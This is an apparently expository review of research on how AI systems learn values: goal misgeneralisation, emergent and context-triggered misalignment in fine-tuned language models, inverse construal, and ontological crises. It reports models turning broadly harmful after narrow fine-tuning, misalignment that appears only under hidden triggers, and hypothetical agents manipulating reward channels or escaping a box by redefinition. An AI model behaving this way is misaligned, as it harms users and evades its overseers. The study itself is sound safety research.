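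Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) that a few examples that distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one may not be enough. Suppose that the two goals call for different behavior in a share α of the training levels, and that an agent can lose at most 1 point in any level. An agent with the wrong goal loses nothing in the remaining levels, so its average loss is at most α. Training rarely finds the best possible agent, and if it accepts any agent within ε points of the best, it may accept this one whenever α ≤ ε. In experiments with a mouse in a maze, distinguishing levels had to make up about 1% of the training levels in one game, and about 10% in two others, for standard training to produce the intended goal.

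Abdel Sadek and colleagues had more success with methods that repeatedly train the agent on the levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible result. An agent with the wrong goal falls short on levels where that goal and the intended one call for different behaviour, so it gets more practice on those levels. In one game, every version of this approach worked when the share was 1%, although standard training failed. But the method must be able to find or create such levels, and the reward in them must be correct. In the earlier example, somebody would still have to decide that a smile without contentment should get no reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still lists goal misgeneralisation as one way AI systems become misaligned.

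### Language models that learned too broad a lesson

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found a simple case in Tülu 3, a language model with public training data. About 250 of the examples teach the model to reject questions with a false premise about an invention, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, the model wrongly replied that he did not. The examples fitted both "reject false claims about inventors" and "reject claims about inventors". The mistake became rarer when the researchers added questions with true premises or removed some of those with false ones.

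In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found a much broader effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained a security vulnerability and did not mention it. When asked questions unrelated to code, the resulting model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and colleagues found 20% of answers misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

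Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither had the same effect. The educational examples contain almost the same code, so the code alone does not explain the result. One explanation is that the original examples fit both "write insecure code" and something broader, like "act with ill intent towards the user". The broader concept no longer fits if the user has asked for vulnerable code to study. On this reading, emergent misalignment occurs when a model learns a concept that covers its training examples and much else.

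*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect with bad advice. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, but training it on the correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

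Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside the model. This tool breaks a model's internal state into features, each with its own concept direction. Of the 2.1 million features, a "toxic persona" feature controlled the misalignment most strongly. It responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The researchers suggest that a model learns many characters during pretraining, its initial training on a large body of text. They think training on bad advice then strengthens the characters who would give such advice, so the model also takes on the rest of those characters' behaviour.

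### Why the broad concept is easier to learn

A model could fit the same examples by giving bad car advice and behaving well otherwise. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, credit Anna Soligo and colleagues with arguing that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to the training task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training schedule to look for a model that fitted the training data at least as well but behaved better on other questions, and they found no strong example.

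Nadaf tested two explanations for why fine-tuning on a narrow task can cause broad misalignment, using a model with 14 billion parameters. The model may treat bad answers as evidence about what kind of author wrote them, or the broad misalignment may be a by-product, because some of the internal changes that help with the narrow task also affect unrelated behaviour. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model process identical answers, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a cautious one, and recorded how its internal state differed. The differences for four unrelated subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would. Adding this shared pattern to the original model caused misalignment in up to 45.4% of its answers. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning prevented both the broad misalignment and the narrow behaviour.

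So the model already had a general representation of recklessness that narrow training could use, which favours the author-based explanation. But Nadaf did not reproduce the effect of the educational control. Models trained on the educational code gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2% for those trained on the insecure code. If the author's apparent intent determined what the model learned, the rates for the educational code should have been lower.

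Li and colleagues reject the idea that fine-tuning turns the model into a generally evil character. They measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's internal space. After fine-tuning, closer prompts drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and training data. When they instead instructed models to act evil, they found no consistent relationship with distance. Rewriting advice as code and code as advice, without changing the content, reduced the misalignment by about half on average. An AI judge scored the answers, and its scores correlated with human ones at only 0.60, but the link between distance and harmfulness appeared in all 12 combinations.

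Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found especially clear cases of misalignment that depends on context. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A model trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, but 25% of the time when told to format its answers as Python strings. Even training on the educational code produced misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the new prompts mentioned an educational purpose.

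These models learned far more than how to poison fish, but they applied the lesson only where something resembled the training examples. A developer who asked only the standard questions would therefore find nothing wrong. This behaviour is compatible with the persona account if a model can learn a character that appears only in certain contexts, as Dubiński and colleagues suggest. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) describes the reason for the broad generalisation as still contested.

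### Telling a different concept from a lack of ability

A system that does badly in a new situation may simply be incompetent there. Shah and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralisation only if the system could still do the intended task and its behaviour achieves some other goal. They count a system as able to do the task if a better prompt or a little more training would quickly get it to do so. When they turned the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and achieved nothing, so they counted the failure as a loss of ability.

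Langosco and colleagues make a similar distinction by comparing how likely an agent's movements would be if it were pursuing some goal with how likely they would be if it were following a fixed routine. In a simple grid, an agent that went to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of pursuing a goal, while one that got stuck had a 0.07 probability. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in more complex environments. It is easier to find a rival concept that predicts what the system will do next, as "go right" predicted that the CoinRun agent would pass through the wall.

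Researchers can also check whether a language model still has the relevant knowledge. Murray and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, said this was incorrect and then gave 5 + 8 = 13 as the correct answer. It could evidently do the sum, so its mistake was to treat the question as one that called for a rebuttal. The model trained on poisoned fish recipes did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA questions that did not mention the sea.

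Quick recovery is weaker evidence. After training on insecure code had made a model misaligned, Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment by training it on about 120 examples of secure code, which suggests that it had not lost the ability to behave well. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a similarly fast recovery in its experiments was largely due to differences in the length of the training answers. Misalignment rates also change substantially with the judge and the threshold, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, and they do not separate misalignment from a general loss of capability. Its benchmark therefore also measures capability and coherence, and compares each harmful training set with a matched harmless one.

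### Does richer pretraining narrow the choice?

One reply to the problem of underdetermination is that modern models no longer learn their concepts from a few labelled examples. The CoinRun agent had no experience of coins outside the game, whereas a language model has processed many descriptions of people who smile without being content. It can therefore represent the difference between smiling and contentment before developers show it any examples, and it has evidence about which one people usually care about. Shah and colleagues note that larger models, more data and pretraining often make systems more robust, but they doubt that developers can anticipate every kind of variation that will matter.

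The work on emergent misalignment partly supports this reply. Zhang and colleagues could use a pretrained model's internal states to predict how well the fine-tuned model would behave on particular questions. Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment through reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer. They suggest that such a limited signal could be enough because it draws on a representation the model already has. Pretraining therefore seems to make a model much more likely to learn some concepts, including ones people would recognise, than others.

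They also include concepts that developers do not want. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origins of the features that control emergent misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. A model not trained on such stories might have learned only to write insecure code. As Yudkowsky's exchange with Legg suggested, a model that can tell contentment from smiling may still learn to pursue smiles.

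## What goes wrong when a machine infers values but misreads how a person sees the situation?

A machine can misjudge what people want by assuming they know what it knows. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, assumes that the person planned with an accurate model of the world. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone standing in a bike lane while waiting to cross a road. An observer who assumes this person knows about bike lanes might conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

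### How people simplify a situation

A construal is the simplified picture of a situation that a person plans with. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, proposed that people choose a construal by weighing its usefulness against the effort of keeping it in mind. They define the value of a construal c as

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|,

where π_c is the plan that looks best under the construal, U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real world, and |c| is the number of causes and effects in the construal. Someone who wants to move a coffee table might think about what happens when they pull it and ignore the couch behind them. This construal takes less effort than one that includes the couch, but it is a poor one if the plan ends with a fall.

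To test the theory, Ho and colleagues had 161 people navigate twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles, and then rate how aware they had been of each obstacle. People generally reported more awareness of the obstacles that the formula counted as worth representing. In another experiment, some obstacles mattered for choosing a route but lay far from the best one, and people's memory for obstacles still matched the formula. So people who overlook part of a situation may be simplifying it sensibly, but a machine that assumes they have seen everything will misread them.

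### Inferring the construal along with the values

Let ζ be a record of the situations a person was in and the actions they took. Standard inverse reinforcement learning can use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each reward function R is given that record:

P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) P(R) / P(ζ).

P(R) is how probable R seemed beforehand. The machine calculates P(ζ | R) by multiplying the probabilities of all the person's actions, assuming that the person wants R and knows T, the true probability that each action leads to each next situation.

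Rane and colleagues replace T with T̃, the probabilities in the person's construal. The machine doesn't know T̃, so it has to infer it along with the reward:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃) / P(ζ).

This problem has been called inverse construal. In the main example, Alice wants coffee and strongly prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she could reach through a building, but she doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. The standard method would infer that she prefers fast food.

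The two calculations can give very different results. Suppose Alice makes three trips in different neighbourhoods. She goes to the bakery on the one trip where it is on the open street, and gets fast food on the two where the bakery is in a closed courtyard. Suppose also that people choose what they think is their best option 95% of the time, and that the machine initially considers both preferences equally likely. If it assumes that she knows the buildings are unlocked, a bakery lover would make these choices with a probability of 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.002, because she would have to go against her preference twice. For a fast-food lover, the probability is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.045. The machine therefore gives only a 5% chance that she prefers the bakery.

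Now suppose the machine assigns a 50% probability to her knowing about the buildings. A bakery lover who doesn't know would make these trips with probability 0.95³, or about 0.86. Averaged over whether she knows, the probability that a bakery lover makes these trips is about 0.43, and the machine becomes 90% confident that she prefers the bakery.

The result depends heavily on how likely the machine initially thought ignorance was. If it had given only a 1% chance that Alice was unaware of the unlocked buildings, it would have estimated a 19% chance that she prefers the bakery. Rane and colleagues point out that people who don't apply for financial support may not know that they are eligible. But a system that assumes ignorance too readily would make the opposite error and keep pressing the offer on people who know about it and don't want it.

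### The maze experiments

Rane and colleagues tested both methods on mazes that resemble Alice's city. Three-by-three blocks of squares stand for buildings. The blue squares are impassable, but some blocks contain a light blue square, called a notch, that people can walk through. Each maze has a pink goal and a yellow goal. The researchers simulated four demonstrators, covering every combination of which goal they preferred and whether they understood notches. They recorded each demonstrator's path through three mazes.

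The hardest case was the demonstrator who preferred pink but did not understand notches. They could reach the pink goal in only one maze and went to the yellow goal in the other two. The standard method confidently but wrongly inferred that yellow had the higher reward, while the joint method inferred the preference for pink. When the demonstrators understood notches, the two methods did about equally well, so considering other construals did not worsen the joint method's performance.

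The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people, who judged whether each demonstrator had realised they could walk through notches and whether that demonstrator preferred the pink goal.

| Demonstrator | Participants who inferred the preference correctly |
|---|---|
| Understands notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Understands notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Does not understand notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
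| Does not understand notches, prefers pink | 70% |

All four results are better than chance. The participants' judgments about preferences correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and at 0.76 with the standard method's. These correlations are based on only four data points, and the hard case accounts for much of the difference.

The instructions helped participants by telling them that people always choose their preferred goal if they think they can reach it, and that some people might not be paying attention to notches. The experiment therefore shows that most people can allow for another person's construal when told what to look for, but not how often they do so unprompted. Even with this help, 30% got the hard case wrong.

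The joint method had even more help, because the researchers gave it the two possible construals. They acknowledge that such a simple hard-coded model would not be enough in real settings, which have countless features that a person might overlook. Some later systems select more of the model automatically. *AutoToM* (2025), for example, describes a program that proposes which mental states, such as beliefs and goals, might explain someone's behaviour, then adjusts the proposal.

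### How large could the harm be?

Rane and colleagues also give a mathematical limit on the cost of ignoring construals. Suppose one machine learns from a person with the joint method and another with the standard method, and both then act in the real world. The difference between the total rewards they can expect, by the person's true values, is at most

γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² × d.

Here γ is the discount factor, written β in earlier formulas, and R_max is the largest absolute value a single reward can have. The mismatch d measures how far the transition probabilities in the construal are from the true ones. Each action in each situation has a total difference, which is the sum, over every possible next situation, of the absolute difference between its true probability and its probability in the construal. The largest of these totals is d, which can range from 0 to 2.

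With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the limit is 90 × d, so a mismatch of 0.1 gives a limit of 9. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, the total discounted reward lies between −10 and 10, so the totals for any two ways of behaving can differ by at most 20. The formula reaches 20 when d is about 0.22, and for larger mismatches it gives no tighter limit than the range of rewards already does.

The mistake about notches is far beyond that point. A person who thinks a notch is solid is certain they would stay put, when in fact they would certainly move through it. That makes d equal to 2 and the limit 180, which is nine times the largest possible loss.

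For smaller mismatches, the formula gives only an upper bound on the harm. Rane and colleagues call the bound tight, following its source, *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020). But the example in that paper meant to show tightness has a loss of γ/(1 − γ) × d. With γ = 0.9 and a mismatch of 0.1, the loss is 0.9, a tenth of the bound. In the example, an expert tries to reach a good state but ends up in a bad one 5% of the time. The same action always succeeds in the learner's environment, but the learner tries to visit each state as often as the expert did, so it deliberately goes to the bad state 5% of the time.

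The theorem was also designed for a somewhat different problem. Viano and colleagues consider an expert who acts under different dynamics from the learner, such as the driver of a car that handles differently. Alice acts in the same city as the machine but plans with a different picture of it. The theorem also assumes that the expert chooses optimally, whereas Rane and colleagues allow for some randomness in people's choices. Viano and colleagues add a term to the bound for such experts, and with four possible moves and a mismatch of 0.1, the total then exceeds 900. The case for taking construals seriously must therefore rest on examples and experiments.

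Viano and colleagues suggest limiting the damage by training the learner against the worst dynamics within a chosen range, which doesn't require working out the expert's dynamics. In their experiments, this did better than the standard method when the mismatch was large and sometimes slightly worse when it was small.

### Inferring what drivers overlook

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) applied a related approach to driving. Someone who has driven for years in North Dakota has probably learned to watch for ice, while a driver from southern California may ignore it. The researchers added such biases to the theory of construals and tried to infer them from how a simulated driver moved.

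The researchers first checked whether the standard method could explain an inattentive driver's behavior by adjusting the reward. In a small grid world, they simulated a driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice, who drove over each of two icy patches between traffic cones about equally often. They gave the standard method the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice. The best imitation it found was more erratic than the simulated driver, sometimes failed to reach the destination and largely avoided the second patch. A more flexible reward might have fitted better, but adding a bonus for ice did not adequately reproduce the behavior of a driver who tended not to notice it.

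Banerjee and colleagues then simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases about ice, cones and parked cars. Their method recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but those about parked cars much less accurately. Drivers lost 100 points and their trip ended if they hit a parked car, but they lost only 10 points if they hit a cone. Parked cars therefore mattered so much for planning that even drivers biased against noticing them usually paid attention to them, and the bias rarely affected how they drove. Missing this bias matters little as long as the driver keeps paying attention, but the machine would have little warning of a bias that affected driving only in an unusual situation.

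The method also worked in ten scenes based on recorded traffic, where it needed about 12 minutes of driving to estimate a driver's biases. But the drivers were again simulated, they kept the same construal throughout a scene, and the machine was given their rewards. Banerjee and colleagues leave testing on human drivers and inferring biases and rewards together to future work.

Real drivers may also simplify differently from the simulated ones. The driving study relies on the theory that people choose the construal that best balances usefulness and effort. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, object that finding this balance would take more work than it saves, because a person would have to consider the full situation to know what to leave out. They propose that people start with an almost empty picture, imagine moving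 through the scene, and add an object only when the imagined path is about to run into it.

They compared the two theories on Ho and colleagues' own data. In two of the experiments, people revealed hidden obstacles by moving a mouse over them, which showed what they looked at while planning. The new theory's predictions correlated with people's behaviour at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the older theory. In a memory test, the two theories did almost equally well.

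The theories make different predictions in cases that would affect a machine's inferences. Suppose two routes look equally good at first, but one is blocked further along. Alice's construal includes the obstruction according to the older theory, but according to the newer one it does so only if she happened to imagine taking that route. A machine that relied on the older theory would assume that she knew about the obstruction. If she later set off towards it, the machine might conclude that she wanted something there.

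People also differ in how they simplify a situation. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues, 2026) found that people were more aware of an obstacle if they were also aware of the obstacles nearest to it, even after accounting for how useful that obstacle was for planning. This effect was strong in some participants and almost absent in others, so a machine with a single model of how people simplify would misread some of them. Rane and colleagues' maze results don't depend on which theory is right, because their method only had to choose between two construals. But a version for everyday life would need some theory to narrow down the possible construals.

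### Do concepts have to come before values?

A later paper, *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), argues more broadly that people and AI systems must align their concepts before they can attempt to align their values. In one example, based on Piaget's experiments, a child who confuses volume with height might struggle to agree with an adult on how to share juice fairly, even if both want to be fair. Similarly, an Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist would struggle to agree on what their science should aim for, because they mean such different things by "motion".

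Kaj Sotala argued in 2015 that safe machines would need concepts like ours, but neither paper by Rane and colleagues cites Sotala. The papers draw instead on planning research and on philosophers such as W. V. O. Quine and Thomas Kuhn, so Rane and colleagues seem to have rediscovered the idea independently. Sotala wanted machines to form human concepts in general, whereas inverse construal is meant to identify which concepts a particular person is using at the time.

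A machine can learn values and concepts together, at least when there are few possibilities to consider. The joint method in the 2023 paper inferred the demonstrator's construal and values together from the same three paths. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) also infers goals and beliefs in a single calculation. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that concepts come first, even though the 2023 paper's title suggests it.

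In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) developed a method for learning people's mistaken beliefs about how their actions affect the world. They report that the method could in principle work without knowing what people want, but that this usually made the correct beliefs too hard to learn. Even when the goal is known, many different beliefs may fit a person's actions. If the machine has only seen someone try to reach one target, it can explain any action by supposing that the person expected that action to lead straight to the target.

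Reddy and colleagues therefore had people perform several tasks with known goals, used their actions to infer what they believed, and then used those beliefs to infer what they wanted in new tasks. In a study of 12 people playing a spacecraft-landing game, the inferred beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. This supports the view that a machine should model how people see a situation before it infers their values there. But the method could infer people's beliefs only because their goals in other tasks were already known. Banerjee and colleagues likewise assumed that rewards were known in order to infer what drivers overlooked.

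Values and concepts may also be hard to separate. In Ho and colleagues' theory, people include an obstacle in their construal because it matters for reaching their goal, so an observer who doesn't know the goal would have trouble predicting the construal.

A machine also doesn't always need to share a person's concepts. To help Alice, it has to work out that she thinks the building is locked, but it should not believe this itself. If it planned using her construal, it would send her to the fast-food restaurant instead of telling her about the door. The child and the adult could agree on a fair division by pouring the juice into identical glasses, where equal heights mean equal volumes. They need a shared concept only when their own concepts give different answers.

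Rane and colleagues' 2024 paper partly allows for this. It observes that people refine their concepts by interacting, and its goal is for people and machines to communicate as well as people do with each other, which does not require identical concepts. The 2025 review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* describes alignment as an iterative process in which people and machines adapt to each other. Takahashi's *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) keeps the idea that something has to come before values, but argues that different ways of representing the world need to be translatable rather than identical.

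The claim is most convincing where the machine has no way to represent what the person sees. Rane and colleagues mention the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and they attribute the death to the car's lacking the concept of crossing a street this way. Joint inference would not supply that concept, because it only compares construals the machine can already describe. If the maze software had recorded notches as ordinary parts of a block, it could not have inferred who had noticed them from any number of paths. The machine would first have to learn the missing feature, as some robots do from people.

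## What becomes of a value when the machine's concepts change?

A machine that learns a missing feature still has to work out how that feature affects the values it already has. Sotala illustrated this in 2015 with Flatland, the two-dimensional world of Edwin Abbott's novel. Suppose the Flatlanders have drawn a rectangle and forbidden everyone to enter it, and then discover that the world also has height. The forbidden area might now be an endless column, a low box, or a sheet with no thickness that anyone may step over.

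Let R be the rectangle, z the height above the plane and h the height of the box. The three rules forbid a point (x, y, z) when (x, y) is in R and

column: z has any value;
box: 0 ≤ z ≤ h;
sheet: z = 0.

On the old plane z is always 0, so the rules agree about every point the Flatlanders knew. No list of those points, marked permitted or forbidden, could show which rule the Flatlanders meant, and they probably hadn't meant any of them. CoinRun's designers already knew they wanted the agent to reach the coin, whereas the Flatlanders have to decide something new.

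Sotala worried that a machine ordered to stay in a box might, if it learned enough quantum mechanics, find a way out that broke no rule as expressed in its new concepts. One reader suggested choosing the simplest extension of the old rule. Another replied that very short computer programs can behave in ways people find wild, so the extension that is simplest for a machine might seem completely alien to us.

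### Who owns the air?

American law once faced the Flatlanders' question. Sotala recounts that it traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land, to "an indefinite extent, upwards", like the endless column. This caused little trouble until there were aeroplanes. Congress then declared the airways public, which left landowners with something more like the low box, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Justice Douglas wrote that otherwise every transcontinental flight would expose its operator to "countless trespass suits".

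One of Sotala's readers pointed out that countries, unlike landowners, expect foreign aircraft to have permission to fly over them. The same new dimension therefore led to different answers for two kinds of ownership, which geometry cannot explain. Sotala guessed that the decision about landowners was made for practical reasons, because a plane high above a farm does the farmer no harm and flying would be nearly impossible if pilots needed permission from everyone below.

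Many new concepts cause no such trouble. Children who learn to tell volume from height rarely have to revise their values, because few of those values depended on confusing the two. When they have to choose between a tall glass of juice and a wide one, they can find out which holds more by drinking them.

### Translating a goal from one model to another

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, looked for a general procedure. One of the paper's examples is an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that contains no atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything.

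Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, for example, maximizes the numbers it receives through a reward channel. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and the agent might manipulate the channel instead.

The procedure applies to finite state models. At each step, the agent takes an action, the world enters one of a fixed number of hidden states, and the agent receives an observation. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of each transition between states. A matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old model has matrices T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ˣ and A₁.

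To translate the goal, the agent needs a matrix φ, whose entry φᵢⱼ is the probability that new state j corresponds to old state i. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it might correspond to:

U_new(j) = Σᵢ φᵢⱼ U_old(i).

De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have nearly the same structure, φ should match their states nearly one to one. The procedure uses a second matrix, ψ, which translates old states into new ones and is roughly the inverse of φ.

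A good pair of translations lets each model stand in for the other. To predict what action x will do in the new model, the agent can translate its current state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. This chain of steps, ψT₀ˣφ, should give nearly the same prediction as T₁ˣ. The reverse chain should reproduce T₀ˣ, and both models should lead the agent to expect the same observations. The procedure therefore chooses φ and ψ to minimize

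Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. For true probabilities p and approximations q, it is Σ p log(p/q), and D adds this up over the columns of the matrices. It is zero when they match exactly. (The paper's printed formula has an extra matrix in each of the last two terms, which makes the multiplication impossible; its description in words gives the terms above.)

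De Blanc tried the procedure on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns there are five squares. A simple search program, run ten times from random starting points, found several different solutions. The best one matched the squares as follows.

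| Square in the new model | Corresponding square in the old model |
|---|---|
| First | First |
| Second | Second |
| Third | Second (probability 0.503) or third (0.496) |
| Fourth | Third |
| Fifth | Fourth |

The old goal gave a utility of 1 to the fourth square and 0 to the others. The translated goal gives 1 to the fifth square and 0 to the others, so the agent still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

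The example is favourable because the agent can see when it has reached the end. If its goal had been to stand in the second square, the same table would give a utility of 1 to the new second square and about 0.5 to the middle one. Whether the middle square should count for half depends on why anyone wanted the agent in the second square, which the matrices don't record.

Even the best translation also predicts some movements poorly. An agent that moves right from the second of five squares will arrive in the third. If it predicts this move through the old four-square model, it gives the third square a probability of only 0.28 and the fourth 0.72. The criterion's penalty for this error is log(1/0.283), or about 1.26, but any translation of five squares through four will make some errors of this kind.

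Averaging also means that no new state can have a higher utility than the best old state or a lower one than the worst. If the agent discovered a danger worse than anything in its old model, it could not assign that danger a lower utility.

De Blanc called the method ad hoc and acknowledged that it would take too much computation for large models. It also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions. De Blanc left open how to handle new sensors, time steps of a different length and continuous models, and recommended studying how people reinterpret their own values. The method would not cover Flatlanders who learned to move up and down, because they would have new actions. If they applied its basic idea anyway, the obvious translation would match each point in space with the point on the plane directly below or above it. That would forbid the endless column, the answer Congress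 rejected for landowners. Later work on "natural latents" examines when two models must share summaries that would make translation easier.

### Judging new concepts by old rewards

Sotala proposed that the machine use its past rewards to decide how to reclassify its concepts. When it learned a new dimension, it would reclassify the affected concepts in whatever way brought the most reward, with the reward function still defined over the old model. Sotala regards human values as concepts tied to past rewards, so people would be doing something similar when they adapt their values.

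A physicist who learns that location is not fundamental in quantum mechanics still knows that jumping out of a sixth-floor window is dangerous, because redefining location would not change the fall. The physicist uses quantum concepts where they help, such as in research, and keeps using ordinary ones to stay alive. Sotala wanted the boxed machine to care in the same way about being in the box in the classical sense, and to regard escape by redefinition as self-deception. He had not worked out a rigorous way to achieve this.

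The proposal works best when the old reward concerned something other than obeying the rule. If Flatlanders avoid the rectangle because it contains monsters that eat them, they can find out whether the monsters reach upwards. But if a machine's only relevant reward was for staying out of the rectangle, all three extensions would have earned it the same reward on the old plane. If it also needed to get to the other side, the thin sheet would suit it best, because it could hop across.

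A reader objected that Sotala had moved the problem to the initial specification. Designers would have to write a reward function in terms of a poor early model of the world, and the function would have to remain right when the machine became far more intelligent than they were. Sotala agreed that this was a key problem. He imagined a kind of childhood, in which people would gradually increase the machine's power while giving it feedback. This would require enough time, and he acknowledged that the machine might end up with values close to its programmers', which other people might not share.

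### Can an agent's ontology stay fixed?

Stuart Armstrong considered what might happen if an agent translated its goal badly. For example, an agent that maximizes pleasure over time might learn from relativity that time passes at different rates for different observers. Depending on how it reinterpreted "time", it might accelerate happy people to nearly the speed of light or forbid them to move.

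In Armstrong's typology, a bigger disruption is not always more dangerous. An agent that could no longer understand the world at all would be harmless, though he thought this outcome very unlikely. If an agent's goal became completely alien, people might notice. He thought the most dangerous outcome was a goal that resembled the old one with a lot of noise added, because the agent would pursue it competently and people would have trouble detecting the change.

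In the discussion of this typology, one reader objected that an agent would never abandon its ontology if its designers defined both its goal and its prior, the probabilities it starts with, over the same set of possible worlds. By Bayes' rule, a hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so the agent can change its mind about which of its original worlds is real but cannot adopt a new one. An agent that could conceive only of corridors with four squares might explain a fifth square by supposing that its wheels sometimes slip. With a richer prior, it might build a good model of the new physics out of the old entities.

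Such an agent has no crisis, because its goal always applies to the world it believes in. But the reader noted that the goal might no longer correspond to reality in the way its designers intended. Without a crisis, people lose the moment when they might have noticed this mismatch. Armstrong later made a similar point about AIXI, which would move from classical to quantum physics by adjusting the probabilities of different programs. Because it makes such adjustments after every observation, nothing in its procedure would identify this change as a time for caution.

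The reader also thought designers were unlikely to specify a prior and a goal in this way, and that how values generalise in less dramatic cases was more important. If values generalised well in those cases, they would probably continue to do so in a crisis.

### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

In later work, Armstrong also treats crises as the extreme end of a wider problem. In the AXRP interview, he describes a continuum from deciding whether a car in a new colour is still a car to replacing one's whole ontology. He calls it "model splintering" when the features that someone used to define a goal no longer occur together. Concept extrapolation is the attempt to extend the goal to situations where this has happened.

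Suppose an agent has a reward function R defined over its old model and then adopts a more detailed one. Let q(w) be the old description of a new situation w, if it has one. An acceptable new reward function R* must agree with the old one wherever both apply:

R*(w) = R(q(w)).

This leaves R* undetermined in situations the old model did not cover. The reward splinters if several natural choices of R* disagree about situations that might occur.

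Yudkowsky gives the example of "rubes", which are smooth red cubes, and "bleggs", which are furry blue eggs. A machine that earns a point for each rube could count red objects, count smooth ones, or take any weighted average of the two counts. With ten rubes and any number of bleggs, all these methods give 10. If somebody adds a furry red egg, the count of red objects rises to 11 while the count of smooth ones stays at 10. But learning that some rubes are slightly purple causes no splintering as long as every purple-red object is still a smooth cube.

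Sometimes a concept has one clear successor, but Armstrong notes that temperature has at least two: the physicist's quantity, which relates energy to entropy, and how hot or cold something feels. His favourite example of a successful extension is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The men who wrote the phrase had not intended that result, but he thinks later generations reached it by extending the idea fairly directly.

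The definition depends heavily on the word "natural". Daniel Filan, the interviewer, observed that the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, keeps reaching new lengths. A person who wants more money in the bank could in principle want less once the blockchain passes a certain length, and no past behaviour would rule this out. A machine that averaged the two possibilities would be indifferent to the person's balance.

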